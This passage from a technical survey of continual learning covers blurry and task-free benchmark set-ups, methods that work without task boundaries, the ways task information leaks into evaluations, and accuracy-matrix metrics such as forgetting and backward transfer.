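In *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference* (2021), Hyunseo Koh and colleagues combined new classes with recurring ones in a set-up called i-Blurry. It is online and task-free, and the experimenter may test the model at any moment. $N$% of the classes are disjoint, meaning each appears in only one task. The rest are blurry and can appear in every task. According to *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (2023), the blurry classes take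 turns as "head" classes, which supply most of the blurry images in a task. The other blurry classes supply a few images, and a second number, $M$, controls how many.

A common choice is $N = 50$ and $M = 10$. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, each task then introduces five disjoint classes that never return, and five of the 50 blurry classes serve as its head classes. The other 45 blurry classes contribute small numbers of images, so examples from half of the classes recur throughout the stream.

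Moon, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Online Class Incremental Learning on Stochastic Blurry Task Boundary*, objected that i-Blurry still puts the same number of new classes in every task. Their version, Si-Blurry, assigns the disjoint and blurry classes to tasks at random, so the number of classes per task varies. It then redistributes a fixed proportion of the blurry images at random across the tasks. They made half the classes disjoint and redistributed 10% of the blurry images. On CIFAR-100 that is 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, so about 95% of the images stay in their class's assigned task.

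The added randomness affected DualPrompt, which adapts a pretrained network without storing images, much more than it affected two methods with a replay buffer of 2,000 images. In Moon and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, DualPrompt's final accuracy was 64.9% on i-Blurry and 56.8% on Si-Blurry, and the standard deviation over five runs rose from 2.0 to 3.5 points. Each replay method scored almost the same on both versions.

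Researchers still use Si-Blurry, for example in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, but its two ratios can differ between papers. *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) keeps the original values, while *GACL* (2024) tests several combinations. Comparing Si-Blurry scores therefore requires checking both ratios.

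*Rethinking Momentum Knowledge Distillation in Online Continual Learning* uses "blurry" in another sense, for a stream with an intermediate stage between tasks, during which data from both tasks are available. This resembles the fading transitions of van de Ven and colleagues. In i-Blurry and Si-Blurry, by contrast, the classes overlap throughout the tasks. If the images are shuffled within each task, the mixture of classes stays constant until the task ends, then changes abruptly when a new set of disjoint classes arrives. A method that monitors the data for sudden changes could still detect this.

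### What a gradual change hides and what it provides

On a gradual stream, tasks have no clear starting point. In the task-free split MNIST, the second pair of digits starts to appear after step 500, makes up half of each batch at step 1,000 and fills the whole batch at step 1,500. Ten steps into this transition, only about one image in a batch of 128 comes from the new pair, whereas all 128 would at a sharp boundary. End-of-task calculations therefore have no natural time to run, so van de Ven and colleagues ran them every 100 steps.

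The transition also puts old and new classes in the same batch. When a batch contains both 0s and 2s, the 0s counteract the downward push that the 2s give to the score for 0, and the network trains directly on telling the two digits apart. Van de Ven and colleagues suspect that regularization methods fail at class-incremental learning because they offer no way to compare classes that never appear together. A gradual stream provides some of these comparisons without any change to the method.

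In the circular schedule, each context overlaps only with the one before it and the one after it, so only 5 of the 10 possible pairs of contexts ever share a batch. With the digits paired in numerical order, 1s appear in batches with 2s but never with 4s. Of the 40 pairs of digits that belong to different contexts, 20 never appear together. Plain sequential training still scores higher on this stream than on the version with sharp boundaries, though the late return of the first pair of digits probably helps too.

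*New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) measures the effect of mixing more directly, by counting how many classes appear in an average incoming batch of CIFAR-10. Plain experience replay reached 23.1% accuracy when the classes arrived one after another and 34.4% with five classes per batch. More mixing also keeps each class in the stream for longer, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from side-by-side comparison and how much from more recent practice.

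*Continual Learning with Support Boundary Experience Blending* (2025) seems at first to conflict with this, because it concludes that a lightly blurred CIFAR-100 stream is harder than a fully disjoint one. Accuracy averaged over the course of training was 59.1% with half the classes disjoint and $M = 10$, compared with 77.6% when all classes were disjoint. The paper's explanation is that the model adapts slowly to the blurry classes, which provide few images at first.

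Part of the difference, however, comes from the test, which usually covers only the classes the model has seen so far. With five disjoint tasks, that means 20 classes after the first task. With half the classes blurry, it can mean 60, since up to 50 blurry classes may already have appeared alongside 10 disjoint ones. *Rainbow Memory* reports that accuracy tends to fall on disjoint streams as the test grows but can rise on blurred streams, because there the test covers every class from the beginning and the model keeps getting more examples of each.

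Final accuracy and accuracy averaged over training also differed on the effect of blurring when Moon and colleagues varied the share of disjoint classes for DualPrompt. Its final accuracy was 72.3% with no disjoint classes and 48.7% with only disjoint ones, so blurring appeared to make the problem much easier. Its average accuracy was 68.9% and 71.5% respectively, which suggests that blurring made the problem slightly harder.

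## How methods work without task labels, and how the labels can still reach them

Most continual learning methods run some steps when one task ends and the next begins. A researcher who withholds the task boundaries has to replace those steps, and most replacements rely on some assumption about the data stream. Even then the experiment may not be task-agnostic, because task information can also reach the model through test batches, class labels and hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training).

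### What methods do at a boundary

At the end of each task, EWC stores the current weights $\theta^*$ and estimates an importance $F_i$ for each one from that task's data. Its penalty during the next task is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose the calculation on split MNIST runs 100 steps late. The stored weights then come from a network that has already begun to overwrite 0s and 1s with 2s and 3s, and the most recent data give importances for the wrong digits. Synaptic intelligence needs the boundaries too, as Hsu and colleagues point out, even though it estimates importance during training.

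LwF copies the whole network when a task ends and uses the copy's outputs as targets during the next task. A copy made late has the same problem as late EWC weights, because it preserves a network that has already started to forget. Methods that generate their replay images usually copy the image generator in the same way.

Replay buffers often use task boundaries to decide how many examples to keep from each task. The replay baseline of Hsu and colleagues divides about 1,100 stored images equally among the tasks so far. After the first task of split MNIST, all 1,100 show a 0 or a 1. After the second, each pair of digits has 550 images, and after the fifth, each has 220. The program has to count the tasks to do this. A multi-head network also needs the task label to select which output layer to train.

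### Filling a buffer without quotas

Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of a stream without knowing how long the stream is or where its tasks begin. For a buffer with room for $M$ examples, it works as follows:

1. Store the first $M$ examples.
2. When example number $n$ arrives, with $n > M$, draw a whole number $j$ at random from 1 to $n$.
3. If $j \le M$, put the new example in slot $j$ and discard the one that was there. Otherwise, discard the new example.

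After $n$ examples, every one of them has the same probability, $M/n$, of being in the buffer. This is clearly true when $n = M$, because the buffer holds everything. Now suppose it is true after $n-1$ examples, so that each is in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$. The next example enters with probability $M/n$. A stored example loses its place only if $j$ is exactly its slot number, which has probability $1/n$, so it survives with probability $(n-1)/n$. Its overall chance of being in the buffer is therefore

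$$\frac{M}{n-1} \times \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{M}{n},$$

the same as for the new example. The argument then repeats for every later arrival.

On a single pass through split MNIST with a buffer of 1,000, images from the first task fill every slot. By the end of the second task, the buffer holds about 500 images from each task so far, and by the end of the fifth, about 200, usually between 175 and 225. The tasks end up with close to equal shares even though the program never counts them. Zhu and colleagues get an equivalent sample in TAME by giving each example a random priority and keeping a fixed number from one end of the priority ranking. The priorities don't depend on arrival time, so early and late examples are equally likely to be kept.

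Reservoir sampling makes no assumption about how the stream changes, but copies the stream's proportions. If one task supplies 90% of the images, that task gets about 90% of the buffer, whereas a quota would protect the rarer tasks. Lamers, Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering-Based Domain-Incremental Learning*, tried to keep a more varied memory for A-GEM. The first few examples become the centres of clusters, and each new example joins the cluster with the nearest centre. When a cluster is full, the program drops its less informative members and moves the centre to the average of those that remain. The memory changes after every batch, but its size stays fixed. On a stream with sharp boundaries, however, the initial centres all come from the first task, so later classes must share clusters that started with other classes.

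Van de Ven and colleagues used reservoir sampling for their gradual, task-free version of split MNIST. Only the domain-incremental runs had no task labels at all. In those runs, experience replay with 1,000 stored images reached 95.7% and A-GEM reached 92.1%, compared with 74.8% for plain sequential training and 98.6% for joint training. Replay therefore kept most of its benefit without task boundaries.

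### Consolidating at fixed intervals

Methods that need a penalty or a copied network are harder to adapt. Van de Ven and colleagues ran the end-of-task steps every 100 training steps, which in effect replaced five tasks with a hundred. They left out EWC because a hundred Fisher calculations would have required too much computation. They also left out two methods that generate replay images because they expected the generators to learn too little in 100 steps.

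The two methods that could use this schedule gained little from it. In the domain-incremental runs, modified SI reached 78.4%, less than four points above plain training, and modified LwF reached 74.4%, slightly below plain training. LwF probably gained nothing because its copied network is never more than 100 steps old. A thousand steps into a new pair of digits, the copy has also spent hundreds of steps on those digits, so imitating it does little to protect the earlier ones. In the sharp version of split MNIST, where the boundaries are known, Hsu and colleagues list LwF at 71.0% and plain training with Adam at 55.2%. The two streams also differ in other ways, so the missing boundaries may account for only part of LwF's lost advantage.

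Consolidating at fixed intervals works only if the researcher can choose a suitable length without knowing how fast the data change. If the interval is much shorter than a task, the method keeps renewing the reference network, and if it is much longer, the method misses whole tasks. The choice of interval can also give the method information about task boundaries. If every task lasts 2,000 steps, a method that consolidates every 2,000 steps does so exactly at the boundaries. An interval of 100 steps would also hit every boundary, but only one in twenty consolidations would fall on one.

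### Updating at every step

Zeno and colleagues avoid the timer by treating each mini-batch as a reason to update. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights $\theta$ and revises it with Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid D_1,\ldots,D_n) \propto p(D_n \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D_1,\ldots,D_{n-1}).$$

Here $D_n$ is the newest batch. The distribution after one batch becomes the starting point for the next, so a change of task needs no special treatment. Earlier Bayesian methods made the same kind of update once per task.

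The exact calculation is impossible for a neural network, so Zeno and colleagues approximate the distribution with a Gaussian. In the simplest version, each weight has its own mean and variance. Let a weight have mean $m$ and variance $v$ before a batch, and let $L_n$ be the loss on that batch. The new mean is

$$\mu = m - v\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial \theta}\right].$$

This looks like gradient descent with the variance as the learning rate. If the expected gradient is 2, a weight with variance 0.01 moves by 0.02, while one with variance 0.0001 moves by only 0.0002. For a smooth loss, their equation for the new variance $\sigma^2$ simplifies to

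$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{v} + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 L_n}{\partial \theta^2}\right].$$

The last term is the average curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves sharply upward, a small change in the weight increases the loss a lot, so the variance shrinks and later batches move that weight less. EWC's importance scores serve the same purpose but are calculated once per task. Both expectations depend on the new distribution, so the algorithm has to approach the solution iteratively.

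If the calculation were exact, the order of the batches would not matter, whether tasks changed sharply, changed gradually or recurred. The Gaussian approximation removes this guarantee. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method, Bayesian Gradient Descent, without any task information. It reached 79.2% on twenty permuted MNIST tasks but only 19.0% on split MNIST and 3.8% on CIFAR-100 with twenty tasks. A ten-way classifier that classified only the last two digits correctly would score about 20% on split MNIST, so a method can run without task boundaries and still fail to prevent forgetting.

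### Detecting a new task

Another approach is to estimate the task boundaries from the data. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, *Task-Free Continual Learning* (Rahaf Aljundi, Klaas Kelchtermans and Tinne Tuytelaars, 2019) does this by looking for a peak in the loss after a plateau. A plateau suggests that the network has learned what it can from the current data, and a sudden peak suggests that the data have changed. The method can then take the same steps it would take at a known boundary. This assumes that the network has time to settle on each task and that the next task arrives abruptly enough to raise the loss.

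TAME, the method of Zhu and colleagues, uses the loss to switch between separate networks, called experts. It starts with one expert and calculates a smoothed loss after each batch, giving a weight of 0.2 to the new loss and 0.8 to the previous smoothed value. An alarm is triggered when the smoothed loss exceeds the mean of that expert's losses over the last 100 batches plus three standard deviations. Suppose the mean and the current smoothed loss are both 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the threshold is 0.41. An unusually hard batch from the same task with a loss of 0.50 would raise the smoothed loss to 0.38, which is below the threshold. The first batch of a new task might have a loss of 0.80, which would instead raise the smoothed loss to 0.44 and trigger the alarm.

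TAME then tries the batch on its other experts. If the smoothed loss of one expert stays under that expert's threshold, TAME switches to it. If none qualifies, TAME creates a new expert. In a stream where the second task of split MNIST came back after the third, TAME returned to the second expert as intended. TAME would not detect a new task that barely raises the loss, but the current expert would already be handling that task fairly well.

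HCL, from Kirichenko and colleagues, monitors likelihood instead. It trains a normalizing flow, an invertible network that converts images into points in a simpler space and can calculate the probability density of any image exactly. Each combination of task and class has its own Gaussian cluster in that space. For each task, HCL tracks the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the batch log-likelihood $S$ over the last 100 batches. It declares a change when

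$$|S - \mu_t| > 5\sigma_t.$$

It then checks whether the batch looks typical of an earlier task before adding clusters for a new one.

The test uses an absolute value because generative models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to the ones they trained on. This happens, for example, when a model trained on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST receives MNIST digits. A test for low likelihood alone could miss this change. HCL detected every real task change in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, including that one. In a few runs it also falsely detected a change, but this did not hurt accuracy much because the model used extra clusters for the same task.

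Both detectors compare whole batches with a recent window, so they work best when each batch comes from one task and the switch is abrupt. In the gradual version of split MNIST, one transition lasts 1,000 steps, ten times the length of TAME's window. The loss could rise so slowly that the threshold rises with it, while the old expert trains on the new digits.

CN-DPM, a 2020 method from Soochan Lee and colleagues, decides for each example whether an existing expert matches it. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, each expert has a classifier and a generative model that estimates how likely an example is. If no expert is a good match, the example goes into a short-term memory, and when the memory is full, CN-DPM trains a new expert on its contents. A batch can therefore contain examples from two tasks, as long as the likelihood estimates are good enough to separate them.

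*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies batch-level detection to language models. The method uses a few examples to find the directions in which the model is most sensitive to the current data, then measures their overlap with the directions stored from earlier data. It reuses an existing set of trainable parameters if the overlap is high, expands an existing set if it is moderate, and creates a new set if it is low. The method reuses or creates a set only when two consecutive windows agree, which reduces false alarms but again assumes that the data stay stable for more than one window.

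### Choosing an expert at test time

After training, a model with several experts still has to select which one should handle a test image without a task label. For each possible answer, HCL adds up the likelihoods of the image under all tasks, rather than choosing one task, and picks the answer with the largest total.

TAME trains a separate selector network for this purpose. During the stream, it keeps a random sample of images, each stored with the number of the expert that was active when the image arrived. After the stream, it trains the selector on this sample with images from all tasks mixed together, so the selector never has to learn one task at a time. For CIFAR-100, the sample has 7,500 images, or 15% of the training set.

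With twenty tasks on CIFAR-100, the selector picked the right expert about 62% of the time when the tasks were groups of consecutive classes and about 79% when they were superclasses. The final accuracy for the consecutive groups was 62.4%. These numbers are hard to reconcile if the test is a choice among all hundred classes, because every image sent to the wrong expert would be misclassified and the experts would have to be almost perfect on the rest. The selector's figure may come from a smaller sample than the final run used. Alternatively, the test may score only an image's position among the five classes of its task, in which case the wrong expert is sometimes right by chance.

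*Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) describes a probabilistic version of the same decision. For each image $x$, the system estimates the probability of each task $t$ and the probability of each class $y$ within that task, and combines them:

$$P(y, t \mid x) = P(t \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, t).$$

It does this for one test image at a time, so it gets no help from neighbouring images.

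A wrong task prediction does not always do much harm. DualPrompt, for example, learns a prompt for each task, which is a small set of vectors fed into its pretrained network along with the image. At test time it selects the prompt whose stored key is closest to the image's features. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* found that DualPrompt identified the right task less than half the time on CIFAR-100. Yet *DualPrompt* (2022) reports that providing the correct task at test time raised accuracy only slightly. It attributes this to a second prompt, shared by all tasks, that remains useful, and to wrong choices tending to come from similar tasks. Good final accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a method has identified each image's task.

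### When the test batch gives away the task

Identifying the task is far easier when the test images are grouped by task. Rajasegaran, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *iTAML*, test their method on a "data continuum", a group of images that all belong to the same unknown task. For CIFAR-100 each group has 20 images. The model finds each image's highest class score within each task, averages these scores over the group, and selects the task with the highest average. It then makes a gradient update on stored training examples from that task and classifies each image in the group among that task's classes only.

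A rough calculation shows how much the grouping helps. Suppose a model picks the right class out of 100 about half the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other 99. If the classes are split into ten tasks of ten, about 55% of its answers fall in the correct task and about 5% in each of the others. Predicting the task from a single image would therefore fail almost half the time. In a group of 20 images, the correct task gets about 11 votes on average and each wrong task gets about one, so a wrong task almost never wins.

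Rajasegaran and colleagues say that task prediction improves with the size of the group, and they calculate that predicting the task with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-100 requires 17 images. With groups of 20, iTAML predicted the task correctly more than 95% of the time and reached 77.8% accuracy after ten tasks, which they report is 21.3 points above the next best method. The comparison includes iCaRL, which classifies each image separately. An ordinary classifier could also add up its scores for each task over 20 images and then choose only among the classes of the highest-scoring task, so the baselines would need the same groups to show whether the lead comes from iTAML's training.

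Papers can omit differences in protocol when they reuse published scores. *iTAML* reports 97.95% for its method on split MNIST, alongside 19.80% for EWC and 24.17% for LwF, which match the ten-way scores in the earlier comparison by Hsu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues later list iTAML's 97.95% under methods that receive the task identity in training but not at test time. That heading is accurate about explicit labels, but it leaves out the information in the groups.

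Grouped images can be realistic, since a camera that stays in one place for a minute produces many pictures of the same setting. But a model meant to classify isolated images needs to be tested without groups.

Batches can leak the task in less obvious ways. L2P, an earlier prompt-based method, chooses several prompts from a shared pool, and *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021) specifies that it does so separately for each image. Suppose an implementation instead chose the most popular prompts across the batch and applied them to every image. Evaluation code often tests one task at a time, so each batch would come from a single task, and the choice of prompts would depend on all its images. The program would use no task labels at test time, but it would benefit from the same grouping as iTAML. Batch normalization causes a similar problem if the network is left in training mode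 during the test, because it then rescales each image's features using averages over the whole batch.

### Task information in the labels and the code

Since the class labels on split MNIST reveal the task, a program that receives a batch of 2s and 3s can update just those two outputs and leave the scores for 0 and 1 alone. Zhu and colleagues call this the "label trick" and ran Bayesian Gradient Descent without it, which is one reason the method has low scores above. Lamers and colleagues prevented the trick by giving every task the same set of labels. Whether using the trick counts as cheating depends on the protocol. Class labels are ordinary training data in class-incremental learning, but a method that uses them to recover the tasks needs each class to belong to only one task and would have trouble on a blurred stream.

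An implementation can also rely on task information when the method is described as task-free. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* classifies L2P as task-free. According to the documentation for CapyMOA, a library for learning from data streams, the library's version of L2P relies on knowledge of the tasks during training. The example code passes the benchmark's `task_mask` to the learner before training starts. Both descriptions can be correct for different implementations, so anyone reporting an L2P result needs to specify which implementation produced it.

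The training schedule may also reveal task boundaries. Zhu and colleagues trained TAME for 200 passes on each CIFAR-100 task and lowered the learning rate after passes 60, 120 and 160. If the high learning rate returns at the true start of each task, the optimizer's schedule depends on the task boundary, even though the detector never receives it. Restarting the schedule only when the detector signals a new task would avoid this. Hsu and colleagues removed one such signal by never resetting the optimizer.

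Task information can enter even during scoring. After HCL falsely detected a task change, Kirichenko and colleagues assigned the extra clusters to the true task before calculating the accuracy for identifying both class and task. They disclosed this step, and it does not affect the main domain-incremental accuracy. But a deployed system would not have the true task labels needed to correct its numbering.

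### Hyperparameters chosen with knowledge of the future

A penalty method such as EWC needs a value for $\lambda$. A low value allows forgetting, and a high one prevents the network from learning new tasks. The best value depends on how many tasks follow the first and how much they differ from it. In a grid search, the researcher trains on the whole stream with each of a range of values and keeps the one with the best final result. The value used during the first task therefore depends on data from the last.

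Hsu and colleagues tuned the penalty methods by grid search and reported the best setting. They also measured how much the choice of setting mattered, in an experiment on 78 two-class tasks from five datasets with the task label available at test time. The table gives the average accuracy after the last task, in percent.

| Network | Plain training with Adam | Plain training with Adagrad | SI, best and worst setting | Online EWC, best and worst setting |
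|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.1 | 77.9 | 80.5 and 66.3 | 82.1 and 61.1 |
| Convolutional | 60.7 | 73.5 | 78.0 and 51.9 | 79.6 and 54.6 |

The choice of setting changed the accuracy by 14 to 26 points. The best settings beat the Adagrad optimizer by only 3 to 6 points, and Hsu and colleagues used Adagrad without searching for good settings. On the convolutional network, the worst settings did worse than plain training with Adam. A researcher who had to choose a setting before seeing the later tasks could have got any result in that range.

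Separate validation images do not solve the problem. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a continual learner may use each task's data only when that task arrives, and argue that this restriction should apply to validation data as well. They still ran grid searches to give every method its best chance, and scored the candidates directly on the test sets because they thought using validation sets would misleadingly suggest that the procedure was fair. Their results therefore show how well each method can perform with a well-chosen setting, but not whether someone could find that setting during the stream.

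Chaudhry and colleagues proposed a partial remedy with A-GEM. They tuned the learner on three of the 20 tasks, allowing several passes over the data, and then evaluated it on the other 17 with a single pass. This keeps the evaluation tasks out of the hyperparameter search. But the tuning tasks come from the same dataset and have the same number of classes, so results on them are an unusually good guide to the evaluation tasks. Three tasks may also be too few to reveal a setting that fails after 17.

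In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024), Sungmin Cha and Kyunghyun Cho tune each method on a stream made from one dataset and evaluate it with the same settings on a stream made from another. Most of the leading class-incremental methods they tested did not show their reported advantage in this test. However, both streams have the same number of tasks, so the length of the stream is still known in advance.

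Another option is to have fewer settings to tune. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) lists having no hyperparameters specific to continual learning as one of the strengths of its method, MISA. General settings such as the learning rate can still carry information from a search. Task-free methods also add their own settings, including detection thresholds, window lengths and consolidation intervals. Zhu and colleagues used the same window and smoothing factor in all their TAME experiments, which is reassuring, though they changed the buffer sizes between datasets.

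The number of outputs can also reveal how many classes will appear later. Hsu and colleagues compared networks that add an output when a class first appears with networks that have all their outputs from the start and train them all from the first task. On class-incremental permuted MNIST, where each scrambled version of a digit is a new class, EWC's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 92.0% when it had all its outputs in advance. On split MNIST it stayed at about 20% either way, so a researcher who tested only on split MNIST could easily conclude that this choice is harmless.

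### Checks for a paper or its code

- Search the training code for `task_id`, `task_mask` and any function that runs at the end of a task. Replace the task number with a constant and repeat the run with the same random seed. If the method really ignores the number, the result should stay the same.
- Shuffle the test images across tasks and classify them one at a time. A drop in accuracy means the model was using the other images in the batch.
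- Print the list of classes the model may choose from for a single test image. In a class-incremental test it should include every class, not just those of the image's task.
- Look for learning-rate restarts, optimizer resets and new output units, and find out what triggers them.
- Move the boundaries. Make the tasks unequal in length, or let one fade into the next, without changing the method's intervals or thresholds.
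- Find out which data determined the hyperparameters, then rerun the method with those settings on a different dataset.

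## The accuracy matrix, per-task curves and final average accuracy

Most scores in continual learning papers come from a single table of test accuracies, the *accuracy matrix*. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato fill it in by testing the model on every task after each training stage. The entry $A(t,i)$ is the accuracy on the test images of task $i$ after training stage $t$, so a stream of $T$ tasks gives a $T \times T$ matrix.

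Here is an invented matrix for a class-incremental run on split MNIST, in percent:

| After stage | Task 1 (0/1) | Task 2 (2/3) | Task 3 (4/5) | Task 4 (6/7) | Task 5 (8/9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 82 | 38 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 74 | 30 | 64 | 92 | 0 |
| 5 | 66 | 24 | 58 | 82 | 95 |

The diagonal (98, 96, 60, 92, 95) shows the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it. The zeros above it are for digits the model has not trained on yet and so never predicts.

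The evaluator has to sort the test images by task to fill in the columns, even if the model never receives a task label. This does not reveal the task to the model as long as the task number is used only for scoring and the model classifies each image separately. On a task-free stream, the evaluator also has to decide when each stage ends, without telling the model. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines each entry with the model choosing either among the classes of task $i$ or among all classes seen so far, so the same trained model has two different matrices.

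### Two averages with similar names

Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A(T,i).$$

In the example, the final average accuracy is (66 + 24 + 58 + 82 + 95) / 5 = 65.0%. If all tasks have the same number of test images, this equals the ordinary accuracy on the whole test set, so it can be computed without sorting the images by task. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use it as the only score for each class ordering they test.

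When tasks differ in size, the plain mean of task accuracies gives too much weight to classes in small tasks. Suppose a CIFAR-100 stream has a first task of 50 classes and five more tasks of ten classes each, and the model ends with 80% accuracy on the first task and 50% on each of the others. The mean over tasks is 55%, but the model classifies 65% of the test images correctly. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) therefore weights tasks by their number of classes.

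Average incremental accuracy also includes the earlier stages. It takes the mean over the tasks learned so far after each stage, then averages those means:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} A(t,i)\right).$$

The means in the example are 98, 93, 60, 65 and 65. Their average is 76.2%, about 11 points more than the final average. The first stage has only one entry, so its 98 makes up a fifth of the score, whereas each entry in the last row makes up a twenty-fifth. A model that starts well and then collapses can therefore still get a respectable average incremental accuracy.

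Rebuffi and colleagues introduced average incremental accuracy as a summary of their accuracy curves. *From Generic to Dedicated* (2026) calls it "averaged anytime accuracy". *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports it in some comparisons and final average accuracy in others, to match the papers being compared. The two measures are easy to confuse. For iCaRL on CIFAR-100 with ten classes at a time, Rebuffi and colleagues report 64.1% averaged over all ten stages, while van de Ven and colleagues report 37.8% after the last stage. The networks and memory sizes also differed, so the choice of measure explains only part of the gap.

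### Forgetting and backward transfer

Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting as the drop from a task's best earlier accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over every task except the last:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{t<T} A(t,i) - A(T,i)\right).$$

The drops in the example are 32, 72, 6 and 10 points, so forgetting is 30 points.

Backward transfer, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, compares the final accuracy with the diagonal instead:

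$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\bigl(A(T,i) - A(i,i)\bigr).$$

Backward transfer is positive if later training raised average accuracy on the earlier tasks and negative if later training lowered it. Here the changes are −32, −72, −2 and −10 points, which average −29.

The one-point difference comes from task 3, which rose from 60% to 64% before falling to 58%. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the best earlier accuracy because it counts such temporary gains as part of what the model later lost. In their example, a task's accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5, so forgetting is 0.3 measured from the best accuracy and 0.2 measured from the first. But accuracy also fluctuates by chance, and a stream with more stages is more likely to include a lucky peak, which then counts as knowledge the model lost.

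Both versions are still in use. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, measure the drop from the diagonal, with expected loss in place of test accuracy. *From Generic to Dedicated* uses the best value instead. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, average the drop over all later stages. By their formula, forgetting on task 2 is the mean of 58, 66 and 72, or about 65 points, compared with 72 if only the final stage counts.

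How much a drop in points matters also depends on the starting accuracy. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) gives the example of a model that falls from 40% to 30% on its first task, losing a quarter of its original accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 80% also loses ten points, but only a ninth of its original accuracy. The paper therefore also reports the relative drop. *From Generic to Dedicated* averages a similar ratio over all tasks, which gives 25.6% for the invented matrix.

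### How the scores fit together

The mean of the diagonal is called learning accuracy. In the example it is 88.2%. Each final accuracy is the diagonal entry for that task plus whatever changed afterwards, and nothing has changed yet for the last task, so

$$\text{final average} = \text{learning accuracy} + \frac{T-1}{T}\times\text{backward transfer}.$$

With five tasks this gives 88.2 − 0.8 × 29 = 65.0. A low final average can therefore come from poor learning, later losses or both. Any two of the three numbers are enough to calculate the third.

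For instance, *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports 36.3% accuracy and 53.2 points of forgetting for ordinary replay on CIFAR-100 with five tasks. Forgetting is normally measured from each task's best accuracy, so adding back four-fifths of it gives the average best accuracy, about 79%. The model had therefore learned the tasks fairly well and then lost more than half of that accuracy.

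### Forward transfer and why it is often zero

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also ask whether earlier tasks help with a task the model has not trained on yet. Their forward transfer is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\bigl(A(i-1,i) - b_i\bigr),$$

where $b_i$ is the accuracy of the untrained network on task $i$. It uses the entries just above the diagonal. On twenty permuted MNIST tasks, which all use the same ten digits as answers, plain sequential training had a forward transfer of 0.9 points. Learning one scrambling of the pixels did almost nothing for the next.

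Testing a network on a task before it has trained on that task is called zero-shot evaluation. Inamdar and colleagues point out that zero-shot accuracy is "trivially zero" when new tasks share no outputs with old ones. A class-incremental network trained only on 0s to 3s has not learned to output 4, even if it has learned to recognize strokes and corners that will help with 4s later. Every entry above the diagonal is then zero for any method.

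Forward transfer can be negative. On split MNIST, an untrained network with ten outputs gets about 10% right by chance, whereas one trained on the first digits gets 0% on the later ones, so forward transfer is about −10 points. In a multi-head network, the new task's head is still untrained and guesses at chance, so subtracting the baseline leaves roughly zero.

Some papers don't subtract the baseline. *Can You Hear, Localize, and Segment Continually?* (2026), a benchmark that uses sound and video, averages the entries above the diagonal. That formula would give about 10% for permuted MNIST instead of 0.9 points, and almost all of the 10% would be chance accuracy.

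Other papers define forward transfer differently. In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020), it is the model's accuracy on a task just after learning that task, minus the accuracy of a separate model trained only on that task. On split CIFAR, the paper reports 6.1 points for its own method and 0.17 for EWC. This version measures whether earlier learning helped the model learn the new task, so it isn't automatically zero when the classes are new.

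Chaudhry and colleagues make a related comparison with a model trained jointly on all the data so far. Their *intransigence* for task $k$ is

$$I_k = a_k^* - A(k,k),$$

where $a_k^*$ is the joint model's accuracy on that task. A large value means the continual learner failed to pick up the new task. If joint training reached 97% on the last pair in the invented matrix, the intransigence there would be 2 points. The poor result on task 3 would not show up, because their results table gives the value only for the last task.

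They interpret negative intransigence as positive forward transfer, but it can also come from a bias toward the newest classes. On CIFAR-100, plain training with 25 stored images per class had an intransigence of −30 points and a final average accuracy of only 12.9%. A network that predicts the newest classes for almost every input will do well on those classes, and it would beat a joint model on the last task without having learned anything useful from the earlier ones.

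### Reading the curves

Each column of the matrix becomes a curve when plotted against the training stage. The five curves from the invented matrix have quite different shapes.

Accuracy on task 1 falls by 8 points at every stage, from 98% to 66%. This steady decline suggests gradual forgetting rather than interference from one particular later task. Accuracy would probably keep falling if the stream continued.

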